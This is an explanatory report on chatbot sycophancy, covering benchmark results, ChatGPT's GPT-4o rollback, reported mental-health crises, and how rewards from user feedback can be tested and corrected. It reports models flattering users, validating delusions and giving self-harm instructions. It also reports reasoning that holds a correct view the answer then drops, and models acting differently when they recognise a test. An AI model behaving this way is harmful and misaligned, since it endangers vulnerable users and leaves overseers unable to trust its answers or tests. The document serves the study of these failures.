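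The study is small, and its simulated user may not behave like a real person in distress. The two graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 for overall good and bad behavior, but the main results held with either grader. The researchers ran the conversations in ChatGPT's temporary mode, which excludes saved memories. A profile of the user can make models more agreeable, so some real users may have received worse answers than those in the study.

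Kirgis and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on how they accessed the model. GPT-4o's score for bad behavior was nearly twice as high through the API as in the ChatGPT window, while GPT-5 scored somewhat worse in the ChatGPT window. OpenAI offers these API versions so that developers can study the models used in ChatGPT. Most published tests use an API, so they may be misleading about what ChatGPT users see.

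The results also varied with the test date. In mid-August 2025, GPT-5 accessed through the API showed about ten times as much bad behavior as good on the same 14 prompts. By early October, the proportions had roughly reversed. An update may explain this, since OpenAI launched a new version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, on October 3. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut the responses that fell short of its aims in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. Other language models graded those responses. The company's figure and the reversal both suggest improvement, so any verdict on "GPT-5" should specify when it was tested.

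Clinicians were fairly positive about GPT-5. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford to compare it with GPT-4o in October 2025. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and tailored its advice to the condition. However, it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made "meaningful improvements" to its safeguards in long conversations. The MIT lab that had earlier studied ChatGPT with OpenAI also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, but still weak when users described feeling addicted to a chatbot.

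### Do newer models still give way?

In October 2026, PCWPlus reported that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong. The company wants ChatGPT to question unfounded claims and offer several points of view while remaining helpful and empathetic, and says the work is not finished. The article supports this with the GPT-5 figures, which were over a year old by then and cannot show how later models behave.

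*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the most demanding recent test, has a language model play a user who is mistaken, confident and unwilling to concede. The simulated user argues with the model under test for up to 25 turns. On each turn it must make a new argument, choosing from 24 tactics such as emotional appeals or plain insistence.

The researchers used 100 questions that assume something false and 100 requests for advice that rest on a stereotype. In one of the factual conversations, the user insists that stoplights detect cars by weighing them, when they usually detect metal. Claude Sonnet 5 judged each answer on a scale from 0 (stating the user's claim as a general truth) to 4 (firmly holding the correct position). Only a 0 counted as giving way, so vague or partial concessions did not. A person who labeled 100 of the answers without seeing the model's verdicts agreed with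 it 88% of the time.

| Model | Gave way on false claims within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Gave way on stereotypes within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false claims include the 2% to 8% of questions, depending on the model, on which the first answer was wrong. OpenAI's model had the lowest rates of the four. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 5 on false claims could be due to chance, since there were only 100 questions, and the two are nearly tied on stereotypes. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged its own answers, which might have helped it.

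These rates do not mean that OpenAI's model agrees with 65% of false claims in normal use. Few people argue about stoplights for 25 messages, and a good answer might persuade a real user, whereas the simulated user never changed its position. But the users at greatest risk in 2025 were talking to ChatGPT for hours and were sure they were right. For them, the last column for false claims may be more relevant than the first.

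Tang and colleagues also examined the reasoning that some models write before they answer. In 50% to 89% of the cases they analyzed, depending on the model, the reasoning still contained the correct position when the model abandoned it in its answer. DeepSeek's reasoning about the stoplights described agreeing as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, but the note did not appear in the answer. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model reaches its answer, but these cases suggest that teaching models more facts would not be enough to prevent sycophancy.

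Reasoning models were not necessarily less likely to give way, either. The researchers tested two finished versions of Olmo3-7b, a small open model. The version trained to reason at length gave way on 62% of the stereotype questions, compared with 44% for the ordinary version.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compares how ten models respond to people describing conflicts in their lives. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, and GPT 5.4 was in the middle. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most sycophantic, as it was in *SPINE*. Many of the models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about conflicts at work, which fits the evidence that raters reward agreement most when it concerns their own conduct.

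TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes five casual attempts to make ChatGPT flatter or agree with the reporter, and the results did not support users' complaints that it was as bad as ever. But a few short exchanges could easily miss the problem. In *SPINE*, GPT-5.6 Terra never gave way on a stereotype within five turns.

TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes a presenter testing GPT-6, a newer model than GPT-5.6, in November. By then, the University of Cincinnati had publicized research by its own staff and Texas A&M, the two institutions behind *SPINE*. The university said that AI companies had made substantial changes to address sycophancy since that research. Together, the tests suggest that flattery is less common than it was in GPT-4o, but that firmness under pressure has improved less, or is at least still unreliable.

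### Why did GPT-4o come back?

Many users disliked GPT-5's restraint and found the model colder. Some told the Times they felt as if they had lost a friend. After users protested, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days of replacing it. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, about nine months after the rollback.

OpenAI had seen this kind of attachment before. In 2020 it supplied the language model behind Replika, an app for creating AI friends. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people inside OpenAI then argued over whether to let Replika use the technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, thought it was risky, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. Krueger later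 said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

The argument about freedom also applies to GPT-4o, and it has some force. People who paid for the old model had tried both versions and presumably knew which they preferred. They may have used it to write fiction or plan their week, with no more risk than from any other program. But the people most upset at losing a chatbot may also be the ones who depend on it most. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

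Like thumbs-up clicks, the protests were a poor measure of what users in general wanted, because people who are content or indifferent seldom campaign about a chatbot. But the protesters were not alone in preferring GPT-4o. When the data company Surge AI had evaluators compare answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 and explain their choices, they slightly preferred GPT-4o overall. Surge AI described GPT-4o as "a sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 as "a polite professional".

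That result doesn't show that they liked the sycophancy itself, because the models also differed in other ways. Evaluators complained that both sounded like a self-help pamphlet, but GPT-4o, for example, tended to try to resolve an emotional problem in a single answer, while GPT-5 asked follow-up questions.

A comment in *Adam Newgas's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong suggests that OpenAI could conclude from the protests either that sycophancy is terrifying and must be avoided, or that much of a model's popularity depends on it. The comment compares OpenAI to a cigarette company that tried to cut off its customers and then gave in, which is unfair to people who just liked GPT-4o's style. OpenAI's position is awkward because both conclusions can be true. If it had used the protests, or the evaluators' votes, to decide which model was better, it would have picked the one that performed worse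 in conversations about delusions.

OpenAI tried to make GPT-5 friendlier without making it sycophantic, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5 To Make It Warmer And Friendlier*. In October 2025 Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could be more of a friend again. Making a model warm but not sycophantic is a reasonable aim, but a difficult one, given how much less accurate models became when Ibrahim and colleagues trained them to be warm. OpenAI would need to test the model's accuracy and how readily it agrees with users after every change in tone.

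### What harm have people reported?

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by November 2025 the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to the hospital and three died. The chatbot said that a young mother in Maine could contact spirits from another dimension, that an accountant in New York was living in a simulated reality, and that a recruiter in Toronto had found a formula that could break the internet. It urged the recruiter to warn national security agencies.

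A count like this can establish that such conversations happened, and in some cases transcripts show what ChatGPT wrote, but it does not reveal how many of the crises would have happened anyway. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so many people will be talking to it when they become ill, and someone who is becoming manic may talk to it a great deal. For the same reason, OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania does not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. The true number of cases is probably higher than 50, though, because reporters could find only the ones that people told them about.

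The best-known case is Adam Raine's. He was a California teenager who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and started talking to it about suicide in March 2025. According to the Times, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him practical instructions shortly before he took his own life in April. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death that August. By November the company faced five such suits.

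The courts have yet to rule on the suits' allegations. Kirgis and colleagues write that, according to legal filings, OpenAI's own account of how it evaluated GPT-5 shows a badly inadequate system for detecting behavior that could lead to such deaths. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was working to make ChatGPT "more supportive in moments of crisis". Its other safety measures in 2025 included reminders to take breaks, alerts for parents and searches for discussions of self-harm. Altman has said serious problems affect "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states", but some mental health professionals told the Times that this may understate the risk.

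In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general also subpoenaed the company. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean the company broke the law.

### How much can be tied to the April update?

Very little of this harm can be traced to the update that OpenAI withdrew. Adam Raine died on April 11, nearly two weeks before its release, and the worrying emails to Altman also came before it. Most of the other cases the Times describes unfolded over weeks or months in the spring and summer of 2025, when ChatGPT was mainly running the restored version of GPT-4o or later revisions of it.

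A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o was the default for about 19 weeks between the March update and the arrival of GPT-5, and the April update was in use for at most five days of that time, less than 4%. If 50 crises had begun during those 19 weeks, with each day equally likely, about two would have begun under the April update. If each day under that update had been five times as dangerous as the other days, the number would still be only about eight.

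The update could still have done damage that outlasted it. A person whom ChatGPT convinced in April that they were a prophet would not necessarily have stopped believing it when the model changed. ChatGPT could also by then draw on past conversations in new ones, so some of the flattery may have carried over. OpenAI could use its records to look for lasting effects. Because the update did not reach everyone at once, the company could check whether users who got it on Thursday, April 24, showed more signs of delusion in later conversations than similar users who got it a day later. The effect of one extra day might be too small to detect, even among hundreds of millions of people.

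## How should a new reward source be tested before it is used?

In its post of May 2, 2025, OpenAI promised to change how it tests and releases models. Outsiders can find evidence of some of these changes in release notes and in system cards, the company's public reports on a model's safety tests. Other promises concern internal decisions that outsiders can't check.

### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

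OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy, at least with GPT-5. The GPT-5 system card lists reduced sycophancy among the model's main advances, and OpenAI measured it both on fixed prompts and in live use. OpenAI also began testing for emotional reliance, which had been only a research topic in May 2025. In October 2025, it created a new set of prompts to test for emotional reliance in an update to GPT-5 Instant.

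OpenAI also began to publish safety test results for updates to existing models. In May 2025 it had said that it published such reports for big launches. The October document covered an update to ChatGPT's default model, as did one from August 2026, which included OpenAI's first tests designed around teenagers. OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the model's lowest reasoning settings because most people use ChatGPT that way.

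It is much harder to tell whether a behavior problem can now stop a release. OpenAI said it would block launches over qualitative warnings even when A/B tests looked good, but the public would not normally learn of a canceled release. The clearest sign of such a rule dates from September 2026, when OpenAI described a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for GPT-6 Astra. This process is stricter than the promise in one way, because it applies before employees can use the model. But OpenAI listed it among its protections against a model that can find and exploit security flaws, and a model could pass a test for that danger and still flatter people.

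Five weeks after making this promise, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, that it had released less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers. Automated monitoring had caught an increase in flagged content, but the checks before release had again missed a problem.

Then, in December 2025, executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2, according to a Wall Street Journal article (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*; reposted in Low, 2025, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). The article does not mention a behavior problem in GPT-5.2, so overruling them was not clearly a broken promise.

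OpenAI has partly kept its promise of fuller release notes. In June 2025, it warned in its notes on a voice update of lower audio quality and rare sounds resembling ads or background music. In January 2026, it announced a change to only a system prompt. But its short notes on changes to ChatGPT's style in 2026 list no known limitations, although OpenAI had written after the rollback that there was no such thing as a small launch. In February, for example, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2 Instant would be more measured in tone, and Altman called the update "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026).

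OpenAI promised an opt-in "alpha" test for interested users and more weight for spot checks, but both promises remain unconfirmed. It planned the alpha only "in some cases", and its release notes don't mention one. Mowshowitz pointed out that an alpha is a release for many purposes, so a company shouldn't give volunteers a model it would withhold from everyone else. Volunteers may also be unusually fond of ChatGPT, which would make them poor judges of flattery.

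### Should users' clicks be a reward at all?

OpenAI did not promise to stop training on thumbs data. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, thinks it should stop and should take no reward from users at all, because reinforcement learning tends to find shortcuts. A model rewarded for solving math problems may get credit for flawed answers, which Shear considers tolerable, but when the reward comes from users' reactions, the shortcut is to manipulate the users.

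Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, called any use of thumbs-up data risky because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong. Mowshowitz would allow OpenAI to use thumbs data to assess a model but not to train it.

Keeping clicks out of training would remove the strongest pressure toward flattery, but using them to assess models can still favor flattering ones. This may have happened when OpenAI chose the April update from several candidates.

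OpenAI holds that user feedback is useful and that the company is responsible for interpreting it correctly. Lambert is closer to OpenAI than to Shear on this point. Lambert faults OpenAI for training directly on user data "without sufficient controls in place" and for making its training more complex faster than it improved its tests.

OpenAI has continued to rely on users' preferences. In a memo in December 2025, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Some employees had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but GPT-4o's popularity led engineers to keep using the signals in later updates.

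If this account is right, users' preferences had shaped GPT-4o well before the April update, which would help explain why the March version was already too eager to please. OpenAI told the Journal that it had since adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balanced feedback with expert review and testing. In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, Tangermann interprets the memo to mean that OpenAI would accept more sycophancy in return for more use. The published parts of the memo don't go that far, though Altman did name a high rank on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) as a goal.

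The evidence doesn't support a complete ban on user feedback. Users know things that hired raters can't, such as whether the code ran or whether a letter got them a refund. Flattery can sway hired raters too, as the choices in HH-RLHF show. The case against clicks is strongest for thumbs-up in conversations about the user's own conduct. A developer could exclude those from the reward and use thumbs-down clicks in such conversations only to find ones for experts to read.

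Companies can also ask the public about general rules instead of about individual answers. Someone asked whether chatbots should praise weak business plans has less at stake than someone who has just submitted one. In April 2025 OpenAI said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback", and in September 2025 it revised the Model Spec partly in response to public input.

### Would another signal be safer?

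In its first post, OpenAI proposed to replace short-term feedback with an approach that would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when collecting and using feedback. Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organization, objected that long-term satisfaction might reflect addiction.

The post did not define long-term satisfaction, and Edelman's objection depends on the definition. If OpenAI measures it by whether people keep coming back and say they are happy, he is right to worry, since someone who depends on the chatbot could do both. It would be better to ask users a month later whether they regret a decision that ChatGPT encouraged, because some will have seen the consequences. Even then, people who still believe in a delusion may answer favorably, and people the chatbot has harmed may never answer.

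Delayed ratings are also hard to train on. Someone who rates ChatGPT after a month may have received 300 answers, and the rating doesn't show which of them helped. Delayed ratings are probably more useful for checking a finished model than as a reward for individual answers.

Another option is to have a language model grade answers by written criteria. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports this kind of approach, because explicit rules can avoid the biases of human raters. But someone has to write the criteria, and the AI-judge experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows how a preference for agreement can get into them.

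The researchers started with 3,602 values based on a study of 308,210 real conversations with AI and picked 20 that were likely to make an AI judge favor sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote grading criteria for each value, following instructions that did not mention sycophancy. The supportiveness criteria gave credit to answers that would "validate their views" and took it away from answers that would "challenge the user's position". The social harmony criteria favored answers that avoided correcting the user, even on factual errors.

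After 1,000 training steps, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% for the versions of Llama trained to show these values and 36.9% for those trained to show their opposites. Training for the value produced the higher rate for all 20 values, and the gap was largest, at nearly 6 points, for supportiveness.

A version trained with a neutral judge scored 37.9%, so emphasizing a value added only about 2 points. The effect is modest and comes from one small model, but it shows that replacing users with an AI judge doesn't automatically solve the problem. The main advantage of an AI judge is that a developer can read its criteria before training, unlike a user's reasons for clicking a button, and remove a line that discourages corrections.

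### What can a developer check before training?

Before a developer trains a chatbot on a new reward, the first step is to check the data separately for cases where the user was right and cases where the user was wrong, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend. They also advise separating the data by subject and by how open the user is to disagreement, because an average can hide large differences. In Chatbot Arena, for example, the preference for more agreeable answers was 7.8 points on contested factual claims but 19.6 points on contested claims about morals and relationships.

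The table gives an invented audit of 10,000 answers that users had rated.

| Was the user right? | What the answer did | Ratings | Thumbs-up | Share thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Agreed | 7,000 | 6,300 | 90% |
| Yes | Disagreed | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| No | Agreed | 1,500 | 900 | 60% |
| No | Corrected | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |

Users who were wrong preferred correction to agreement by 10 points. But across all users, answers that agreed got a thumbs-up 85% of the time, compared with 60% for other answers. A reward model that can't distinguish users who are right from users who are wrong would therefore learn to favor agreement by about 25 points, even when the user is wrong. This is a risk with business plans and quarrels, where the conversation may not contain enough information to judge whether the user is right.

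In this example, it would be better to give the reward model a fact-check of the user's claim along with the conversation, so that it can learn when users want correction, than to give more weight to ratings from users who were wrong. Counting each of those ratings three times gives the two groups equal weight, but it only halves the gap in favor of agreement, to about 13 points. Even counting them ten times leaves a gap of 1 point.

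The audit depends on accurate labels. If 5% of users are wrong and an automated grader mislabels 7% of all claims, more than half of the claims it marks as wrong will be right, so people need to recheck that group. The developer should also record how often users clicked the buttons at all, since nearly all users ignore them.

Next, the developer should measure the reward tilt by scoring answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user on the same prompts. Shapira and colleagues compared the top scores as well as the averages, which is sensible because strong training favors the highest-scoring answers. Matching the answers in length and warmth would make the test more reliable. The test should also include prompts where the user is right, since a good reward should favor agreement there.

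The developer has to test the whole mixture of rewards this way and compare it with the old mixture because, as the worked example showed, a model can become much more sycophantic even if the combined reward still favors correction. The developer can use the rule for comparing two versions to limit how much the tilt increases. If β is 2 and the developer will accept at most a 10% rise in the odds of agreement, the tilt may increase by no more than log(1.1) / 2, or about 0.05 points. A real developer would have to estimate β from earlier training runs.

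### How should the training runs be set up?

If the reward passes these checks, the developer should train at least three versions of the model:

- one with the new reward alone;
- one with the planned update but without the new reward;
- one with the full update.

Training a model on the new reward alone should show what behavior that reward encourages when no other reward counteracts it. Comparing the full update with a version trained without the new reward shows what the reward contributes in practice. OpenAI has never published that comparison for the April 2025 update.

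OpenAI usually tests small changes separately, which can miss harm that appears only when they are combined. Removing one change at a time from the full update is a better way to look for such harm. With five changes, this takes six training runs, while testing every combination would take 32.

A developer could save money by trying a smaller model first. But some effects of narrow training have appeared mainly in large models, so a good result from a small one doesn't show that the reward is safe. Repeating the important runs would also help, since two runs with the same data can turn out differently.

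The developer should increase the weight on the new reward in stages and decide beforehand what result would stop the next increase. Counting changes in wording at each stage, such as the extra goodbyes at Meta, would catch a problem earlier than reading conversations.

Short training runs can also be misleading, because the effect may still be small when they end. In the experiment with AI judges, the gap in inappropriate agreement was only 0.34 points after 10 steps. It grew to 1.07 after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, with no sign of leveling off.

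### Which results should count?

The developer should judge the finished model by measures that the new reward does not train it to improve. This rules out thumbs-up clicks and may also rule out choices between two answers. OpenAI's A/B tests included such choices, and if Schechner and colleagues are right about LUPO, the company had been training GPT-4o on them. In that case, the April A/B test was even more circular than OpenAI's posts suggested.

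A separate organization runs LM Arena, but it doesn't solve this problem because its visitors may share many of the preferences of ChatGPT's users. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals did far better there than OpenAI expected, yet improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. This doesn't prove that those versions flattered people, since users may reasonably prefer clearer answers from a model that is no more capable. But a developer who sees such a result should investigate what users liked.

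Better measures include prompts with known mistakes and experts who review advice without knowing which model version wrote it. If an AI judge supplied the reward, a different judge should grade the tests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took some care over this, giving their test grader different instructions from the training judge and labels for whether each claim was valid.

A developer also needs about 120 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in inappropriate agreement from 5% to 16%, and more than 1,000 to detect a rise from 5% to 8%. A quick test by a few employees could therefore catch a large change but easily miss a small one, which would still affect many people in a service as big as ChatGPT.

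The last step is to test behavior that nobody meant to change, such as the flagged content in the withdrawn o4-mini update. Mowshowitz criticized OpenAI for testing only for particular faults. He wanted its staff to brainstorm what else might go wrong and to test every rule in the Model Spec that a model might break.

Those tests would be valuable, but they would not have found the goblins, which broke no obvious rule. To find unexpected changes, a developer could give the old and new versions thousands of ordinary prompts and look for any consistent difference, whether in word choice, length, tone or the number of questions. People would then have to decide which differences mattered. A gradual release with automated monitoring could catch some of the changes this comparison missed.

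### Can a penalty remove the bias?

A reward that fails these tests may still contain useful information. Shapira and colleagues propose correcting it by taking points away from answers that endorse a user's false belief:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ × A(x, y)

Here A(x, y) is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it does not, and the penalty λ applies only when the user is wrong. The paper's sixth theorem gives the smallest penalty that keeps training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start:

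λ = max( 0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀) )

As in the earlier theorem, m₁ is the average of exp(β r) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among correcting answers. The penalty is zero if training without it would not have increased agreement.

In the worked example with a weight of 0.4 on the thumbs signal, agreeing answers scored 0.2 points above correcting ones, so the penalty is 0.2. It lowers the rate of agreement from 39% to the original 30%. Every agreeing answer loses the same amount, so the penalty doesn't change how the reward ranks one correction against another. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that meet the limit, the one trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary training would have produced.

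But this limit is too loose for people used to the previous version, which in the example agreed with mistaken users only 5% of the time. Keeping the new version at that rate would require a penalty of 1.2 points, enough to cancel the whole change in tilt from −1 to +0.2.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation and might not work on new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts on which the user is wrong. This penalty stops the average rate of agreement from rising, but the model may still become more sycophantic on some subjects if it becomes less so on others.

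The main difficulty is finding a reliable agreement detector. The detector could be an AI judge, a small trained model or a probe on the chatbot's activations. It has to recognize implied agreement, such as when the chatbot leaves out facts that count against the user. The developer also needs to know whether the user is wrong, or the penalty on agreement will discourage the chatbot from agreeing with people who are right.

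Training can exploit a detector's mistakes just as it exploits flaws in a reward. Suppose a fifth of the agreeing answers in the example are so vague that the detector misses them. With a penalty of 1.2, the detector would find agreement in only 4% of the new model's answers, but the true rate would be about 15%, because training would have made vague agreement more common. A developer who used the same detector to test the model would think the penalty had worked.

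Shapira and colleagues have not tested their exact correction in training. They think reducing sycophancy is fairly easy with a reliable detector, and that the harder question is whether developers can keep the other benefits of training on preferences. Their theorem identifies the mathematically smallest change to the model, but users might still find the result less helpful.

### What would this cost, and what would it miss?

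The extra training runs would probably be the largest expense. Testing would also delay releases, but GPT-4o's major updates came about ten weeks apart, so two more weeks would have been inconvenient but not crippling. Testers might have more trouble getting that time when a company feels threatened. In December 2025, Altman wanted OpenAI to pause side projects for eight weeks to concentrate on improving ChatGPT.

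The audit also reduces users' privacy. Conversations about health and relationships need the most checking, but users least want strangers to read them. Automated graders reduce the number of human readers, though someone still has to check the graders. Volunteers could supply some conversations, but this sample might leave out the people who most need protection.

Too much testing for sycophancy could make a model needlessly disagreeable. A developer who counts only inappropriate agreement will favor a model that argues with everyone, so the tests should also count how often the model challenges users who are right.

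Even a careful procedure would miss some harm. Tests that last a few weeks can't show what happens to someone who relies on a chatbot for a year. Averages can hide the problem when a model flatters only susceptible users, as one did after Williams and colleagues trained it on simulated feedback. Developers can look for this by testing with different user profiles, saved memories and long conversations, but they have to guess which users and situations matter.

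Newer models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-6 Astra system card that this awareness limits what its alignment tests can show. A model might correct an obviously planted mistake in a test but still praise a real user's bad plan. Prompts that closely resemble real conversations would help, as would measuring sycophancy in live use.

A reward that passes once can become worse later. If a new version drives away people who want frank answers, more of the next round of clicks will come from people who like being flattered. The developer would then be training on feedback from a different group of users, even if nobody had changed the reward's weight or calculation. The audit and the matched pairs take little enough work to repeat each time the company collects new data.
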